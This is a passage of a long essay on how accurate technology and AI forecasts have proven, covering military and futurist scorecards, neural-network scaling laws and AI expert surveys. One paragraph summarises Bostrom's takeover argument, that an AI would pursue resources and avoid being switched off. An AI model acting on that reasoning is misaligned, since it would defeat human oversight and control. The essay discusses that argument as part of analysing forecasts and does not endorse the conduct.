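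Albright's judges rated the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" Forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes got some of the best ratings, and forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright suggested that computers and communications had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could follow a trend.

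Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. A second list in the same book counts against a kinder reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they thought each item merely had a good chance. That list held 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83%. They must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely.

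Kott and Perconti found a similar difference between fields. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 87% on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. A gap this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one treats half-right forecasts.

Their overall figure of 76% needs more caution. They left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. The list includes both forecasts, so one of them was almost certain to be marked correct. The ten judges were senior US Army scientists, and Kott and Perconti, who helped to run the army's research laboratory, concluded that such forecasts are useful for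 planning research. However, the judges gave their verdicts about two years before the 2020 deadline. This probably lowered the score, since most of the forecasts said that something would exist by then, and some of those marked wrong still had time to come true.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, early or late. If someone in 1990 predicted that armies would be able to buy a certain robot in 2010, the margin would be six years, so the robot would have to go on sale between 2004 and 2016. A robot that went on sale in 2003 would be too early under this rule, but the forecast would succeed under Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only that the robot exist by the deadline. If the robot went on sale in 2014, the forecast would succeed under the first rule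 and fail under the second. The 14% from Fye and colleagues is therefore mainly a measure of timing, while Kott and Perconti's 76% is closer to a measure of whether the technology was feasible by the deadline.

The lists also differ in difficulty, and hardly anyone recorded what a sensible person would have guessed at the time. In 1981, forecasters named nine developments in mental health care that would happen by 2011 and nine that wouldn't. Kott and Perconti report that the forecasters were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. That is close to the military score, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

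Even a perfect score can be uninformative. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain did not leave until 31 January 2020. Someone who bets this way will rarely be wrong, but will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

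The company behind the Fye study later applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more, this time covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Predictions for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten, and events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. But the researchers could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. If events that never happened were harder to verify, the sample overstates the forecasters' accuracy.

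All these studies score only the forecasts that were made, so a list could be 90% accurate and still omit the most important new technology. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it in enemy hands.

### Kurzweil's scores and Luu's futurists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has received very different scores for similar predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 127 of 147 predictions (86%) as right or nearly right. Luu, an engineer who has worked at Google, graded the list that Diamandis had cited and found four of 59 right (7%). Luu counted a prediction as right only if it came true as written and by its date, and noted that the correct ones were mostly safe predictions, such as the continued spread of hearing implants.

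Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. None of them did well. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right in the part of a 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right. O'Neill, who in 1981 still predicted many space colonies by about 2010, got none of his few checkable predictions right.

Luu blames the failed forecasts on a shallow understanding of the subjects and a habit of applying one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth. He wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would add more than a year every year. He had rounded up the current figure, which was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and he assumed the gains would accelerate although they had been steady or slowing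 for decades.

For contrast, Luu chose from memory some people who had predicted well. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, made nine predictions in 2004, most of them about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, including Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, and a more important one than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it. Their predictions were in memos that became public through the antitrust case against the company. The memos gave no dates, so Luu could not calculate a percentage correct, but he considered their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's predictions and much more ambitious.

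Luu attributes these successes to deep knowledge of the field and constant inside information. Luu also admits that choosing the successful predictors from memory may have biased the comparison, and it almost certainly did. Lifchits and colleagues warned about this problem, because selecting experts who turned out to be accurate reveals very little about experts in general. Luu's best defence is that Yegge kept making good predictions after Luu first noticed him.

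Luu also gives Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, as a counterexample. Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors' but said there was "no chance" the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. A study that used Ballmer as its example instead of Gates would have reached the opposite conclusion about insiders.

### Karnofsky's more generous reading

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI, and had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He had the consultancy Arb Research score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction.

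Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and none of the fiction that had made them famous. It scored predictions made at least 30 years before they were due. Most had no clear due date, so Arb used the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). In the table, hard predictions are those rated 4 or 5, and the percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

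| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | How it would affect the economy or culture | Hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 | 6% of 17 |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's forecasts impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. All three writers predicted what technology could do more accurately than they predicted its effects, although this comparison rests on few forecasts for Asimov and Heinlein.

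Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. If every near miss and ambiguous case counted as wrong, which is harsher than Luu's own rule, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu also found items marked right that could not have been wrong, such as a series of questions about computers in professional sport and a statement that something "may well" happen. But Luu grants that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

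Karnofsky and Luu also read the same evidence about Kurzweil differently. Volunteers had graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019. They gave about as many "true" or "weakly true" ratings as false ones for 2009, but more than half of their ratings for 2019 were flatly "false". Karnofsky judged Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions for 2019 and found that only three came out as true. Averaging is the better method because each volunteer had rated a different selection, though it can hide a prediction that most of its raters thought was true.

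Karnofsky and Luu disagree mainly about what the old forecasts imply for forecasts of AI. Karnofsky argues that if novelists guessing casually could get up to half of their predictions right, then researchers who weigh evidence and state probabilities should be taken seriously. Luu replies that extra work helps only if it improves the numbers that determine the result. In one long report Karnofsky relied on, changing the assumed future price of computing moves the estimated chance of transformative AI from 34% to 88%. Luu says the price estimate did not come from an expert in chips or computer design.

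Karnofsky and Luu can both be right, because Karnofsky needs much weaker evidence from the record than Luu demands. A 40% hit rate on non-obvious predictions is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast without reading it, but it doesn't justify assigning a 40% chance to a particular machine arriving by a particular year, especially since Arb had to supply the years for most of the predictions itself.

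### The Extropians and cypherpunks

The studies so far score individuals or mixed collections of authors. Scoring one group on everything it believed would be more useful for judging insider communities. The Extropians are a good candidate because they had opinions about almost every technology. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as Californian futurists who wanted to develop all of these technologies as fast as possible. They overlapped with the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an Observer cover story, called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and opened with a member discussing what body he would like after uploading his mind to a computer.

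*A Double Feature on The Extropians*, by the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), introduces two studies of the group. One reports how much of today's argument about the dangers of AI had already appeared on the group's mailing list in 1996. The other, which Matthews's remark about the Extropians refers to, reviews forecasts from 1995. Drexler, the cryptographer Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids, neither of which has happened.

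Other members were wary of dates. In a 1998 exchange preserved in Hanson (1998), *The Problem with Futurism*, Max More, who co-founded the group's institute, said he would not predict when a breakthrough in life extension would come, because nobody could predict when the discoveries it depended on would be made. A 1996 post, *PREDICTION*, described an old magazine's drawing of a lunar colony and called its lack of a year a "good move." More's caution was reasonable, but anyone scoring the group must therefore supply the deadlines.

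The forecasts in the table below had 20 years from 1995 to come true. A forecast is a hit if people outside the community were routinely using the technology by the end of 2015, late if they were not but are by December 2026, and a miss otherwise.

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption for everyone | Hit | Web browsers and online shops relied on it well before 2015 |
| Digital cash without banks | Late | Bitcoin began in 2009 but won a mass following only later, mostly as an investment |
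| Prediction markets | Late | Americans began to bet on elections this way in large numbers in 2024 |
| AI that can do much intellectual work | Late | Chatbots came into general use after 2022 |
| Molecular manufacturing | Miss | Chemists can place a few atoms at a time |
| Indefinite lifespans | Miss | People still age and die |

Only one of the six forecasts (17%) had come true after 20 years, but four (67%) had after 31 years. Counting the later ones as hits is generous. The cypherpunks hoped people would buy groceries with Bitcoin, but few do, and prediction markets have not become a normal way to settle scientific disputes, as the economist Robin Hanson wanted them to.

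The choice of calls matters just as much. Adding uploaded minds, the revival of frozen bodies and the asteroid-eating machines lowers the 67% to 44%. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the archive at about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors. Nobody has scored them all, and the six calls in the table are there because people still discuss them, so the count is a rough illustration and should not be read as a base rate.

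It does match Albright's and Kott and Perconti's results in one respect. All four technologies that arrived process information, and the two that did not would have to rearrange matter or living tissue. This may be partly because programmers could build some of the information technologies themselves. In a comment published by Roots of Progress, a founder of the Extropy Institute credits the member Hal Finney and several others with creating Bitcoin. Nobody has established who created it, but it took a few people with ordinary computers, which would not be enough to cure ageing.

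Matthews trusts the people who took AI seriously a decade ago and treats the Extropians as a warning, but the two groups overlapped. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nick Bostrom, all prominent in the later debate about AI, had been on the Extropian list. In a November 1996 message, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) already called technologies for enhancing intelligence "far more powerful" than the material abundance nanotechnology promised. The same circle was early and largely right about AI, and wrong or very premature about nanotechnology and ageing. An outsider who gave it one overall rating for reliability would have trusted it too little on AI and too much on nanotechnology and ageing.

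### Specialists, generalists and dates

None of these studies asked specialists and generalists the same questions at the same time, so none can show which group forecasts technology better. Armstrong and Sotala tried to compare them on AI, but the comparison failed because of a spreadsheet error. Luu's comparison favours specialists, but Luu picked them knowing how things had turned out. In Mullins's study, as in the solar forecasts, trend lines did better than expert opinion. The difference in accuracy between fields has better support than either Luu's or Mullins's result, since Albright, and later Kott and Perconti, found it in lists written a generation apart. Whether a forecast concerns computing or communication may therefore deserve more weight than the forecaster's job.

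The counts are more useful for showing the difference between predicting feasibility and predicting timing. In an informal post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reported the impression that futurists had been much better than educated opinion at judging what technology would make possible, but were often too optimistic about timing and had little idea of the social effects or of which working inventions would sell. One reader gave the example of airships, which people had imagined since the late 17th century. They were right that airships would fly, but nearly everyone was wrong about their use in war.

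Muehlhauser had not counted anything, and his method is weak for technologies that nobody has yet built or ruled out. He judged these by where informed opinion was heading, so a futurist would get credit whenever experts came to agree with the forecast, even if they were all mistaken. The counts still fit his impression fairly well. The three novelists did best at predicting what technology could do, and military forecasters did well when any technology ready by the deadline counted as a success. When Fye and colleagues required long-range forecasts to come close to the right year, six out of seven failed.

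Whether those errors lean towards optimism depends on who was forecasting. Mullins found no lean in either direction, but her sources were mostly reports from governments, the United Nations and research institutes. Kurzweil and the Extropians were enthusiasts, and their errors were mostly optimistic. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded some of Kurzweil's predictions noted that several he made for 2009, such as live captions in glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation, came true about a decade late, and that his forecasts about hardware and biology had fared worse. Adding ten years to the enthusiasts' software predictions would have made several of them correct, but no similar adjustment would have corrected the prediction of unlimited life by 2011.

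## Neural networks and scaling: a minority view that proved right

The AI that arrived later than the Extropians expected came from neural networks, which most AI researchers in the 1990s and 2000s thought unpromising. A few researchers insisted even then that neural networks would work. From about 2017, another small group, which overlapped only partly with the first, argued that simply making the networks larger would keep improving them.

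### Keeping faith with neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights or parameters. To train it, programmers show it examples with known answers, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error slightly. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised the procedure in 1986. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun used it to train networks to read handwriting, and he says that by the late 1990s banks were using them to read more than a tenth of American cheques.

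Most specialists still preferred other methods, for good reasons. Support vector machines, the leading alternative, read handwritten digits about as well as neural networks did. Training them was also guaranteed to find the best solution of its kind, while a neural network could settle on a poor one and needed a lot of tuning by hand. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland carried on with their students. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun argued in writing that methods like support vector machines would need far too many examples to learn a task like vision, and that networks with many layers could do it with fewer. Their claim was about feasibility, and they gave no date.

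Some strong evidence for neural networks appeared before most outsiders took notice. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a many-layered network to cut a speech recogniser's word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The same year, a network from Schmidhuber's group beat human volunteers at recognising German traffic signs.

The result that converted the field came in 2012, in a contest called ImageNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. The winners in 2010 and 2011 got 28.2% and 25.8% wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that got 15.3% wrong, while the best rival got 26.2% wrong. That margin of 10.9 points was more than four times the previous year's improvement.

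ImageNet was a much better demonstration to generalise from than Simon and Newell's programs, because it used messy photographs from the web and the organisers kept the test answers secret. The winning network followed LeCun's design of the 1990s quite closely but was far bigger, with about 60 million parameters against 60,000 in his best-known digit reader. It learned from 1.2 million pictures on two chips made for video games. The sceptics of 2000 had not misread their evidence, since nobody then had the data or the computers that later made networks win. The believers were right that networks could work, but they could not have said when this would become clear.

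### Measuring the effect of size

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, measured how errors fall as training data grows. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time and covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the error was proportional to m^β, where m is the amount of data and β is a negative number. The measured values of β lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theorists had mostly expected −0.5 or −1. For translation β was about −0.13, so ten times as much data removed about a quarter of the errors, compared with two-thirds if β had been −0.5. Better network designs reduced the error at every amount of data but did not make β more negative.

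Hestness and colleagues had mainly varied the data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) tried to predict the error from data and network size together, and a group at OpenAI then did this for language models on a much larger scale. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

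Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Given enough data, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 0.95. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a fall of 16%. For their largest model the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right token. For a model ten times as large it gives 1.93, or about 14%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could vary the ratio of its width to its depth fortyfold with only a small effect on the loss.

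"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made the modest prediction that "larger language models will perform better and be more sample efficient than current ...". It added that the curve of falling loss must eventually flatten, because the loss can't reach zero. A few months later OpenAI tested the prediction with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model used to fit the curve. GPT-3's loss was close to the extrapolated curve.

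This was trend extrapolation in the manner of Wright's law, but OpenAI could get a new data point by training a bigger network, while solar forecasters had to wait years for the industry to produce one. The weakness was that nobody could explain the scaling law as well as Intel's engineers could explain rising clock speeds. Because those engineers knew why speeds had been rising, they could see that the reason was disappearing. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the scaling law unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local fits that need not hold elsewhere. A cautious outsider in 2020 could reasonably have expected the next tenfold increase in scale to work and doubted the one after that.

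### From predicted errors to predicted abilities

The formula forecast how well a model would predict text, but not whether the model could do arithmetic, write programs or hold a job, which is what most people wanted to know.

GPT-3 showed that a modest drop in loss could come with a much larger gain in ability. OpenAI also trained smaller versions, the next largest of which had 13 billion parameters. By the scaling formula, the full model's loss should have been 18% lower than that version's. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions right and less than a tenth of three-digit ones, while the full model got all of the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones right.

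A steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes ten in a row only 11% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes them 60% of the time. Forecasting the ability requires knowing how many steps the task has and how the loss relates to accuracy on each of them, and nobody knew this for most useful tasks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

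The 2020 paper also gave wrong advice about how to spend a training budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to very large models such as GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when the computing budget grows tenfold. They traced the earlier mistake partly to a fixed training schedule, which had made short training runs look less effective than they could be. They then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times as large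 and had taken about as much computing to train.

Developers have since gone much further in the same direction. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models now train up to 100 times past the point that Hoffmann's team considered best, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. The insiders of 2020 were right that scaling would keep working but badly wrong about how to scale. Their prediction held because the mistake made progress more expensive without stopping it.

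### The case against scaling

The best argument against scaling came from the scaling law itself. The fitted exponent for computation was only 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. No company could pay for that, and the supply of human text was also limited.

Other critics doubted that the loss measured anything important. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that scaling laws were observations that could stop holding, as Moore's law had, and that the quantities improving with scale did not capture genuine comprehension. LeCun, who had been right about neural networks, was also sceptical about scaling. In early 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year,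 chatbots were correctly answering questions about this example. In December 2024 Sutskever, a winner of the ImageNet contest and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its familiar form because there was only one internet to train on.

Deep learning did not stall where Marcus expected. Language models went on to write software and prove famous conjectures. But he had also recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols, and language models do something like that when they run code and check their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

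The arguments about diminishing returns have held up better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in predicting text underlies most advances in AI, and published OpenAI's own measurements in support. Mowshowitz points out that these measurements show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but almost all of the improvement came after pretraining.

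Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the company had changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score. Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't test the scaling law, because it plots loss against time. A test requires plotting loss against computation, which Raschka would like to see.

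Broader measures of ability did not stall between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That comparison depends on the index's units, though, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree always represents the same change in temperature. This objection equally weakens claims that progress has accelerated and claims that it has stalled.

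### Right for the reason given?

Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers instead of for predicting text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists their scores on a general index of ability as 127 and 149, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Testing conditions varied, so small differences on this index mean little, but a forecaster who knew only the losses would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

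Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study, went on to co-found Anthropic, and in December 2026 both played down the role of computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish used this figure, though it makes Anthropic look efficient, to argue that regulators should lower their threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of the company's own models.

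"Most" may also leave out the largest models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even a model just under that limit could have used about 300 times as many operations as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³. Scale clearly accounts for a large part of the progress since 2020.

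Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. They think the second figure understates the contribution of the designs, whose main benefit was to let developers train much larger networks without the training breaking down. Davidson (2026) likewise observes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do almost nothing for a small model and help more as the computation grows.

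Researchers need computation to find better algorithms because they have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same labour and ten times the computation for experiments would progress 2.8 times as fast.

The narrow prediction, that larger networks would predict text better, was right for the reason given. Many people drew a broader belief from it, that AI would become powerful mainly because companies trained ever larger models. They were right about the outcome but only partly right about the cause. There is a precedent in solar power, where trend lines also did well by including improvements that nobody could yet name. The cause matters to anyone who has to write rules, and lawmakers took the insiders' explanation more literally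 than the evidence allowed. California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the regulations.

### The people who worried before 2015

The AI-risk community that Matthews met at the 2015 conference had made a different prediction, and its central argument did not depend on ImageNet or a scaling curve. The best-known version is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that humans control the fate of other animals because humans are more intelligent, and that no known law prevents machines from becoming more intelligent than people. A machine pursuing almost any goal would be better able to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. AI could therefore be the most important technology in history and a very dangerous one. The argument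 includes no date and applies equally to any method of building AI.

The AI-risk and scaling communities overlapped, and Chris Olah and Dario Amodei belonged to both. But someone could accept the argument for AI risk without accepting the one for scaling, or the reverse. Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, later credited Amodei with foreseeing that larger networks would keep improving.

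Matthews blames having dismissed the AI-risk community on a distrust of anything that sounded like futurism, as well as on expecting mainstream institutions to react first. A self-described "grumpy empiricist", Matthews could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI able to outsmart a person took too many leaps of imagination. The conference took place in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed and before anyone had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

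There is still no self-driving car that can go anywhere, while AI systems have learned to write software and prove theorems. A prototype on a road was easier to picture than an abstract argument, but it was a poor guide to which technology would change more in ten years. Matthews also had measurements available in 2015. In the three years since the ImageNet result, the winning error rate had fallen from 15.3% to below 7%. That wasn't proof that AI would outsmart people, but it was a good reason to look into the question before writing against it.

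Matthews does not claim that the community was right about everything, and notes that its members disagreed about how dangerous AI would be. The mistake was refusing to consider that AI might matter enormously. In 2015, Matthews would have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, but now treats one with extreme scepticism. That is a sensible correction, because sceptics who keep listening can still change their minds in response to new evidence.

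The case for Matthews's new trust in this particular community is weaker. Its members were right that AI would become important, but events since 2015 have not settled their most serious claim, that AI might escape human control and destroy humanity.

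## How AI insiders' dated forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score the claim that AI might destroy humanity, but many smaller forecasts about AI have reached their target dates. The most useful come from large groups who all answered the same questions, because a group's record includes the people who forecast badly.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts on many subjects but usually don't specialise in the one at hand. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, meaning their answers were known and the forecasts could be scored.

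Four of the 38 concerned how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
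| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each question. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four answers depended mainly on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who misjudged that would have done badly on every question. Together, the four provide little more evidence than a single question would, and favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

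Over all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. The experts had also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Someone who expected rapid progress in everything would therefore have done better on AI than on hydrogen, even without knowing much about either.

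Individual participants in both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The questions favoured such programs, because many asked about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the program that extended the trend.

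The institute also checked whether accurate short-run forecasters held particular views about the long run, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that people who fear extinction from AI have better judgment than people who dismiss the danger, or the reverse.

### Surveys of AI researchers

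AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform humans at every task. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by about 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date was 2047 in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Question wording can't explain a shift of 13 years, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. The mix of people might explain some of it, because the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, compared with 738 from two venues the year before. But the obvious explanation is that language models had surprised AI researchers. An estimate that moves 13 years in little more than a year can't have been based on much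 evidence.

Respondents also gave very different answers to similar-sounding questions. In 2023 the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this inconsistency among the main weaknesses of such surveys, along with the possibility that AI optimists are more likely to take part.

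A survey's headline year depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Forecasts of specific milestones are easier to check, and AI reached several of these milestones earlier than expected. Survey respondents in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. Respondents in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028, and coding agents were doing work of that kind by 2026.

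The worst miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had been too cautious as well, giving AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

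### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey every few years can't show which people forecast well, because the respondents change. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month and is due to run until 2028. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and people who work on AI policy. In the first three rounds, experts from these four groups gave much the same forecasts, which doesn't fit the popular idea that economists doubt AI and industry staff exaggerate it.

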